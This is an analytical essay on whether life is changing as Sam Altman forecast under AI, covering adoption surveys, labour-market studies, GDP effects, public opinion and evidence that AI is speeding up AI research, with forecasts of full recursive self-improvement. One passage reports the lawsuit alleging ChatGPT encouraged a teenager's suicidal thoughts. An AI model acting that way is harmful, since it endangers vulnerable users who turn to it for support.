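People also need time to adapt. Suppose they take twelve months to adjust to each major change and can deal with only one at a time. The second change comes two years after the first, and each later gap is half as long as the one before.

| Change | Gap since the previous change | Month it arrives | Month people finish adjusting | Time from arrival to adjustment |
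|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 12 | 12 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 24 | 36 | 12 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 36 | 48 | 12 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 42 | 60 | 18 months |
| 5 | 3 months | 45 | 72 | 27 months |

For the first three and a half years, people seem to keep up. In month 41, someone could truthfully say that people had adjusted to every earlier change within a year and were halfway through adjusting to the latest. But the fourth change comes only six months after the third, before people have finished adjusting, and by the fifth they are falling far behind. Once the gap d between changes is shorter than the adjustment time A, each new change adds A − d months to the backlog. Past success in adapting is therefore little evidence about the future unless one also knows how close d has come to A.

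The example is too pessimistic in some ways. People can adjust to several changes at once and skip others. A company that never learned to use one AI model can go straight to the next. AI may also help people adjust faster. In the a16z interview, Altman said that a child or an 85-year-old who had never used AI could open ChatGPT's voice mode and soon do something impressive.

But changing how one works usually takes longer than learning to use a tool. Altman is a good example, because few people have better access to AI or more reason to use it. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated how much inertia people and the economy have. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted that although he has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, he still clicks through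 his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list much as he has for twenty years.

This inertia supports his forecast that daily life will stay much the same for now, but it weakens the claim in *The Gentle Singularity* that society "adapts quickly". Society can have this inertia and still adapt quickly only if people's feelings adapt much faster than their habits and institutions do. That seems plausible, since a person can stop being amazed by AI within weeks and still not have changed how they work three years later. If so, people may be calm about AI without being prepared for it.

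Altman has said something close to this. In the second translation on 凤凰网, he described the central problem as a mismatch in time, because machines develop on machine time while people still live on human time. One of the hosts had just remarked that every technology since fire has had drawbacks, but that people used to have time to deal with them. That probably makes the past sound better than it was, since the other technologies in this comparison also did serious damage while people were working out what to do.

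### Altman's sense of time

In the same interview, Altman said the strangest part of living through this period was how odd time had come to feel, and that he felt this much more strongly than any other single change in his life. 凤凰网 published both Chinese translations, which agree closely on this remark.

It gives his forecast some support. If a distorted sense of time stands out more than any practical change, his daily routine may well have stayed fairly constant, as the to-do list suggests. But a distorted sense of time is far from the "uneventful" passage through superintelligence that he wished for in 2025. He also sees models that the public does not, and his industry may be an especially disorienting place to work. He recalled a close friend telling him that all he had to do to succeed in AI was not go crazy. He first took this as a joke, but now takes it seriously after meeting more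 people in the field.

Altman connected the feeling to how hard it has become to predict the future. According to 凤凰网, he said people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately, and people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but he could not say confidently what would happen in 2029. In *The Gentle Singularity*, by contrast, he had stressed how wild 2025 would have sounded in 2020. Perhaps the early 2020s now look more predictable to him than they did at the time.

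The OpenAI head's uncertainty about 2029 matters more than his memory of 2020. If even he cannot predict the next three years, few people will know to retrain before their jobs disappear, and most will start adjusting only after each change arrives.

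## What people have experienced since 2022

In July 2026 Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He called it the moment he and others used to talk about "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

If he is right, anyone can start checking his forecast that life will stay mostly familiar against how people now work and spend their days. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and economists, pollsters and government statisticians have measured much of what has happened since, mostly in rich countries.

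### Who uses AI, and for what

About half of US adults (49%) used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 5,119 people for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The size of the increase is approximate because Pew changed the wording of its question in between.

Half of American adults did not use chatbots at all. About 24% used them every day, including 4% who did so "almost constantly". The most common use was searching for information (42% of adults), and smaller shares used them for medical advice (20%), emotional support (10%) or companionship (4%). Among people with jobs, 38% used chatbots for work. Many people also come across AI without looking for it. Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were not sure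 whether they did.

Gottfried and colleagues also found that three in ten adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% thought chatbots hurt it. But roughly three-quarters of users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, and almost as many said the same of their relationships. These answers, which cover only the chatbots of early 2026, fit Altman's claim that the things people value most will last.

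Americans use chatbots less than Europeans and people in some emerging markets do. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) shows that in surveys the polling company Ipsos ran for Google, chatbot use between 2023 and 2025 rose from 20% to 40% in the United States, from 34% to 57% in Europe and from 47% to 74% in a group of emerging markets. Ipsos (2026) reported that in 20 of the 21 countries in the latest round, more than half of respondents had used some AI application in the past year.

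By OpenAI's own count, reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), more than a billion people use its products each week. People on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and by then they had tried about twice as many kinds of task.

Companies use AI differently from individuals. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* summarises Anthropic's 2025 data on how people use Claude. In about half of chatbot use, people worked on a task together with Claude. When businesses connected their own software directly to the model, they handed over 77% of the tasks completely. But few businesses go that far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review of the American evidence by Federal Reserve staff, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

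### How people spend their days

In 2025 the average American aged 15 or over spent 9.8 hours a day on sleep and other personal care, 5.2 on leisure, 3.3 on work and 2.0 on housework, according to an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that asks a sample of people to account for a whole day. The work figure looks low because it includes weekends and people without jobs.

Video takes up about half of that leisure time. A trade body for video advertisers calculated from the same survey that people watched for 2 hours and 37 minutes a day, according to PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* (2026). The trade body has an interest in the result, but it used official data. This was the fourth year in a row that video took up more than half of leisure time. Altman's guess that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024 looks right on this point.

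Time-use surveys are poor at detecting AI use, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that 35% of employed people did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked, but it cannot measure how much of that work they gave to a chatbot. The main figures count only a person's main activity at each moment, so an accountant who writes a report and one who asks Claude to write it both count as working. Even people who use chatbots for fun would barely change the averages. If a quarter of adults each spent 20 minutes a day talking to one, the national average would be five minutes.

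In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, 54% of adults across 32 countries said that products and services using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that life has hardly changed. The question is broad enough to cover social media feeds and navigation apps as well as chatbots, and part of the period came before ChatGPT. People may also be spending the same hours on the same activities, but doing them in a way that feels new.

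### Pay, hours and jobs

The most careful study of workers comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations they expected chatbots to affect early, including accountants, journalists, software developers, teachers and office clerks.

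They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (non-users' pay after − non-users' pay before)

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and recorded hours changed for chatbot users and non-users. If both groups' pay rose by 5%, the estimated effect would be zero, even if users earned more to begin with. The estimated effects on both pay and hours were very close to zero, and the study ruled out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large gains in productivity.

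Chatbots did change how people worked. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own versions and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried one and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with an active policy had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote. 85% of users put the time they saved into other parts of their job, which helps explain how AI could spread through offices without showing up in time-use surveys.

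In the United States, the Budget Lab at Yale looked for large movements between occupations. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of workers in the jobs it can do best should shrink. Over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to about August 2025, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The researchers wrote for Brookings that their method might miss small, early effects but would detect widespread disruption.

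Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, may have found a limited effect of AI on employment. They used payroll records from ADP, which pays the staff of many American firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month until June 2026. Like the Yale group, they found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

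Workers aged 22 to 25 fared much worse if they were in exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while employment of people the same age in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would now stand at 110% of its old level instead of 89%, and

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

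so it was 19% smaller than it would have been. In data to July 2025 the gap was 15%. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing the ones they had, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not to help with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the work, they acknowledge that the gap shrinks after they allow for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their best reason to suspect AI is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which makes it difficult to blame expensive borrowing.

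A later study did not find the same trouble among new graduates. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, and some business leaders expected a dreadful summer. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked official survey data for June, July and August 2026. Graduates' unemployment always rises in those months, so they compared the figures with earlier summers, and also with older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not yet started, raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no spike or significant rise.

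### Why the studies disagree

| Study | People covered | Latest data | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark | December 2024 | Chatbot users and similar non-users | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
| Yale Budget Lab | The whole US workforce | About August 2025 | The mix of occupations now and earlier | Hardly any change |
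| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time staff of US firms that use ADP | June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | A 19% gap |
| Fairlie and Wu | US graduates aged 22 to 25 | August 2026 | Summer 2026, earlier summers and other groups | No significant rise in unemployment |

Some of the disagreement is only about scale. Suppose young people in exposed jobs make up 3% of a workforce. If their number is 19% lower than it would have been, total employment is about 0.6% lower, or less if firms hire other people instead. The Yale group could easily miss a change that small, though it would matter a great deal to the young people affected.

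The more serious difference between the Danish and American payroll studies is that they use different comparisons. Employment of young people in exposed jobs fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms using chatbots were not responsible, because workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost young staff at the same rate as the others. This counts against the view that AI is taking entry-level jobs, since the firms using AI should then be the ones that stop hiring.

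It is not conclusive, however. Suppose half the firms in an occupation adopt AI, but all the firms in the occupation cut junior hiring by 10% because their managers have read that AI will soon do the work. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would show no effect, while comparing the occupation with others would show a 10% gap. AI would have caused the gap in a sense, though no AI system had done anyone's job. Both comparisons would give the same results if employers had cut back for a reason unrelated to AI.

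Unemployment figures also leave out some graduates who are not working in their field. A computing graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who stays on for a master's degree falls outside Fairlie and Wu's sample. Neither would appear in the software jobs that Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to jobs that people can do remotely, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they had measured persisted after they accounted for remote work.

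Researchers do not agree on which jobs are exposed. Some estimate which tasks AI could do, while others count what people use it for. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that many occupations rank differently on the two measures. ADP's sample also differs from the country as a whole, because its clients tend to be large firms with a higher share of exposed jobs.

Young people seem to be losing ground in office jobs that AI can partly do, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. The Danish study offers the best evidence about cause, but it is the oldest. Carollo and colleagues judged that effects on the labour market were small and mixed so far, and that most of the transition was probably still to come. Fairlie and Wu report that Altman has said he expected more displacement by now.

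### Output and prices

Americans are spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, so one might expect a visible effect on the whole economy. Furman (2026), an economist who advised President Obama, estimated this effect in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*. He used a Federal Reserve forecasting model to simulate the economy without the extra spending, then compared the result with what had happened.

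By the third quarter of 2026, the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, roughly two months of ordinary growth. Spending was about 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but most of that money bought imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Rising share prices had also made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, the construction and this extra consumer spending had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

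Neither figure includes what people produced with AI. Furman left productivity out of the simulation and called the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agreed that the effect seemed small, since the recent improvement in American productivity had mostly begun before generative AI spread. GDP also captures little of a free chatbot's value to the person using it. The figures fit Altman's forecast of slow economic disruption, but they show none of the much faster growth that he expects AI to bring.

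People have noticed AI's effect on prices in the shops. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, reported that data centers' demand for memory chips has raised the price of consumer electronics. Even a family that has never used ChatGPT may pay more for a phone because of AI. Carollo and colleagues found that price rises linked to AI were large enough to push up overall inflation.

The gains have been unevenly spread. Since ChatGPT's launch, seven companies have more than tripled in value and account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Spending on new factories, adjusted for construction costs, fell by 22% in a year, and spending on offices fell by 13%.

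### People for whom the change was abrupt

Students choosing a degree have to guess what AI will be able to do by the time they graduate. Fairlie and Wu found no surge in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. But someone who started a computing degree that autumn would look for work in about 2030, and nobody knows what programmers will be doing then. An 18-year-old who gives up a planned career because of AI has experienced a large change that will not appear in surveys of working hours or pay.

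Some people have lost their jobs. ABC News described thousands of job cuts that employers attributed to AI, in industries ranging from technology to airlines. Employers may prefer this explanation to admitting that they hired too many people or that business is bad. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argued that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs that firms were cutting. For the worker, a dismissal is just as abrupt if the stated reason is false. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) has begun to use unemployment benefit claims to track job losses linked to AI, which should eventually give a better count than company announcements.

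The worst alleged harms have affected a few families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts (*Raine v. OpenAI*). OpenAI has denied responsibility. Other families have sued Character.AI, which offers AI companions, over the deaths of minors who used it.

National averages do not reveal rare harms like these. If something terrible happened to one in 100,000 of a billion ChatGPT users, it would affect 10,000 people, but figures for the average user's happiness or working hours would barely change. Similarly, the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship, according to Pew, are a small share of the population but number about ten million.

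### What people feel about AI

Pew Research Center has asked Americans about AI in daily life since 2021. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports the latest answers, from 3,488 adults.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
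| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Altman predicted in 2024 that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when AGI came and then go back to normal. ChatGPT was not AGI, but its release is the closest precedent, and the public reacted in nearly the opposite way. In Pew's December 2022 survey, about two weeks after the release, people were hardly more concerned about AI than they had been a year earlier. Concern jumped over the next eight months and then stayed at that level for three years.

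The share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Concern about AI did not fall over that time, which suggests that using a product every day doesn't make people relax about it. Adults under 30 use AI especially heavily, yet 48% of them expect it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over. The share of people who are mainly excited about AI has halved since 2021, so getting used to it may have made people less amazed without making them less worried.

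However, concern has not grown since 2023, even though AI has improved enormously. The survey question measures only whether concern outweighs excitement, so the answers don't separate mild unease from dread, and someone who is concerned about AI can still have an ordinary week. People were also more likely to expect AI to be bad for society (40%) than for them personally (31%).

Americans did become more worried about jobs, with the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rising from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that between 61% and 65% of every age group said it was too fast. These views fit poorly with Altman's expectation that the transition will feel "manageable".

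People can also attribute too much or too little to AI. If a computer fault grounded flights for a day, a stranded traveller might blame AI without good evidence. If AI found flaws in a hospital's software and a hasty repair shut the system down, patients would not know that AI was involved. Opinion polls measure how the transition feels, which is what Altman's forecast is about, but they are an unreliable guide to what AI is doing.

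### The average person and superintelligence

"Little changed" fairly describes pay, hours and leisure for the average worker in Denmark or the United States up to the dates in these studies. It is less accurate for the work people do, and it is wrong for some young people trying to start a career. Much less is known about poorer countries, though chatbots have spread fastest in some of them.

Most of the measurements also predate the AI most relevant to the forecast. The Danish records end in 2024, the time-use survey in 2025, and the payroll data and the last Pew survey in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. Nobody has yet measured a year of ordinary life with models that capable, and no member of the public has lived with superintelligence.

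Life may have changed little over the past four years because organisations are slow to make use of AI, or because AI was not yet good enough to do most jobs. Even a perfect record of those years would leave it hard to tell which, since both explanations are consistent with small effects up to 2025. But they lead to opposite forecasts. If organisations are the obstacle, a much better model might make little difference for years. If weak AI was the obstacle, as Andreessen suggests, life could start to change quickly soon after the models improve.

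Repeating the Danish study with data from 2026 and 2027 would help show which explanation is right. If workplaces that use the new models still hire and pay people much as other workplaces do, slow organisations would be the better explanation. If hiring and pay begin to differ between the two groups, the calm years since 2022 will have been a poor guide to later years.

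## AI that speeds up AI research

If life has stayed much the same because AI was too weak to do most jobs, how long that continues depends largely on how fast AI improves. AI companies now use their own models for part of their research. Each better model can do more of the research for the next one, so each round may take less time than the last. If the smooth experience that Altman predicts ends, this feedback is the most likely cause.

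Recursive self-improvement is partial when AI writes code and runs experiments while people choose the problems and judge the results. It is full when an AI system designs and trains its own successor without them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses figures up to May 2026, concludes that the company is probably heading for the partial kind and has not reached the full kind. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write it, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

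### Why doubling times might shrink

One equation covers both steady and runaway growth:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is AI's capability, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly today's capability feeds into further gains. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is greater than 1, growth is super-exponential, and the solution is

x(t) = x₀·(1 − t/T)^(−1/(p−1)), where T = 1/((p−1)·k·x₀^(p−1))

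Each doubling then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so progress slows down if p is less than 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time, which makes p about 1.32.

| Capability, compared with the start | Length of the latest doubling | Month reached | Month reached at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 9.6 months | 22 | 24 |
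| 8 times | 7.7 months | 29 | 36 |
| 32 times | 4.9 months | 40 | 60 |
| 1,024 times | 1.6 months | 54 | 120 |

If capability first doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 54 months instead of 120, and the last five take only 13. Any number of doublings would take less than 12/(1 − 0.8), or 60 months, so capability would become infinite at month 60. Since that is impossible, growth must slow before then, perhaps because the company runs short of chips or of improvements to find.

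Kelly objected to Kurzweil that the steep part of an exponential curve appears later whenever the chart is drawn later. That objection doesn't apply to this curve, because its steep part stays just before month 60. The curve is still smooth all the way there.

The acceleration would be hard to detect in the first two years. After 22 months, capability would have grown fourfold, compared with about 3.5-fold at a constant pace, and measurements of AI capability can easily be wrong by that difference.

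### What decides p

A better AI adds to the research effort, but the improvements that remain are usually harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability raises the effective research effort by 50% and makes further progress 20% harder. The growth rate rises by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, so the next doubling takes 20% less time, as in the table. If further progress became 50% harder instead, the two effects would cancel and growth would be exponential. If it became more than 50% harder, progress would slow even as AI did more of the work.

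The tasks that still need people also limit the feedback. By Amdahl's law, if coding is half of AI research and AI makes it eight times faster, research overall goes about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace unless AI also took over some of the other half. As in the wider economy, most of the potential speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, so a company could spend years with its research partly automated and see only modest gains.

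Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its staff began producing code faster than people could review it, and they now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Computing power is the other main constraint. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time on expensive chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to use them. They could still speed up progress by choosing better experiments, a skill that people in the field call research taste.

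### More code and more experiments

The largest figures measure the amount of code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code in May. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, suggests several reasons, including that AI may write longer code than people would for the same task, and that much of the code may be barely useful. Kwa still thinks Anthropic's researchers may be working more than twice as fast as they would without AI, though others at METR disagree.

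In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because of its sample size and framing and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research published a piece titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*.

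Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic can't necessarily train its real models 52 times faster.

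Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. This comparison favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

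In September 2026, OpenAI published similar data in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reported that by mid-August its AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, so a failed eight-hour experiment counts as much as one that leads to a discovery.

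OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since its records began in January 2025, though it had much more computing power too. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

### Better-chosen experiments

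*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose experiments well. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as selecting text to train a small language model. The experts and models could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

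The main score was the computing time the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the computing time the model needed. A model that needed 20 hours when the expert needed 40 scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost about $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every 3 months after that.

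This looks like a strong sign of super-exponential growth, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they compared final results regardless of the time taken. On that measure, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One possible reason for the difference is that results improve very slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better model can match the expert's final result many hours sooner. Saving those hours is still valuable to a company short of chips.

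The models mostly combined or adapted known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with an essential part that was new to the literature. They found none among the experts' submissions either, so the test provides little evidence about whether models or experts would be more likely to produce a major new idea. The test also gave both groups a quick, reliable score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' savings fell by roughly half.

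*TasteVal* doesn't test whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. People agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI's research proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches. That test would also give a low score to a brilliant idea that nobody else had.

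Jaffe and Sherburn used their results to estimate whether the feedback could sustain itself. In the economic model they used, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, this requires each extra point on a general index of AI capability to raise research effort by about 17%. Cunningham's team had estimated the actual increase at about 9%. If AI ran the whole laboratory, better choice of experiments could make up the difference for most of the values that the team considered plausible. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, it could do so for at most half of those values, and for none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

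### Faster gains in capability

Code and experiments matter here only if they lead to better models sooner. METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside attempt to measure whether they do. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

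The result depends on how one analyses the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If so, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

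In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was technically correct, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

| Source | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
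|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Longer code is not always better |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their output, compared with no AI | 4 times | People judge this badly |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time, compared with human working time | 3.1 times | Includes failed work |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Efficiency with computing time, compared with the best experts | 2.3 times | Small tasks with clear scores |
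| METR, as reported by Lorica | Pace of Anthropic's progress, compared with its earlier pace | About 2 times | Depends heavily on the choice of tests |

These figures measure different things, but Anthropic's eightfold increase in code has come with only about a twofold increase in the pace of progress. Amdahl's law predicts such a gap. Because of this gap, headlines about how much code AI writes greatly exaggerate how fast AI is improving.

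### Whether limits on computing power will keep growth smooth

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development without many more chips and much more data. The feedback would have to make AI vastly more efficient with a company's existing resources and last a long time. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years. Patel's summary gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

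Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. He and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a plan in either case. On Erdil's view, Altman's forecast is the likelier outcome, but a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years is too high to justify telling people to expect an uneventful transition.

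*METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. It calculates that the length of tasks AI can complete had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes much of this acceleration to companies rapidly increasing the share of their computing power spent on reinforcement learning. That share can't keep growing so fast once it is large.

Patel expects the feedback to outweigh the obstacles. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026) argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many measures of success that a computer can check, including how well a model predicts unfamiliar text. He thinks AI could soon produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Cindy Wu objected that deciding what to measure and collecting suitable data are most of the work. Patel replied by citing a study he had helped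 fund, which found that since 2019 better training data had contributed more than better model designs to progress in the first stage of training. The data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter it and to generate more. AI could plausibly find such methods too, but the study covered only publicly available data.

Anthropic expects that even if AI can fully improve itself, bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as slow drug research and fixed election dates, will still limit how quickly most people feel the change. Altman makes a similar argument, but Anthropic adds that it can't predict what will happen when rapidly self-improving AI meets slow human institutions.

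### How to tell whether doubling times are shrinking

A single speed-up doesn't show that growth is super-exponential. If successive doublings took 12, 12, 6 and 6 months, the pace would have doubled once, and growth would then have been exponential again. In the worked example, the doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. To show super-exponential growth, researchers need several doublings on the same measure, each clearly shorter than the last.

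Epoch AI found that a one-time change fitted the evidence best. On three of its four measures, AI jumped and then improved two to three times as fast as before, after companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several continuously accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well.

A few models are not enough to establish whether AI progress is speeding up. Anthropic illustrates faster progress with three Claude models. In March 2024, Claude could complete tasks that take people about 4 minutes. A year later it could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. Task length thus grew about 22-fold in the first year, doubling every 2.7 months, and eightfold in the second, doubling every 4 months. Taken alone, these examples show progress slowing, although METR's broader trend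 shows it speeding up.

The tests can also become too easy. Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to know how much better it was than earlier models. Combining companies' revenue can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that AI companies' total revenue was growing faster each year, but mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, was becoming a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold, so the total could accelerate even if neither company's growth did.

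The evidence would be better if every leading company tested each new model, as soon as it was trained, on the same set of very hard tasks chosen in advance. The companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they had used, so that outsiders could tell how much of any improvement came from better research rather than more computing power.

In October 2027, METR could also repeat its study of Anthropic. If the company were still improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, AI's help would look like a one-time speedup. If it were improving them four times as fast, without a matching increase in computing power, the case for shrinking doubling times would be much stronger.

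## How OpenAI's warnings fit with its predictions of a gentle transition

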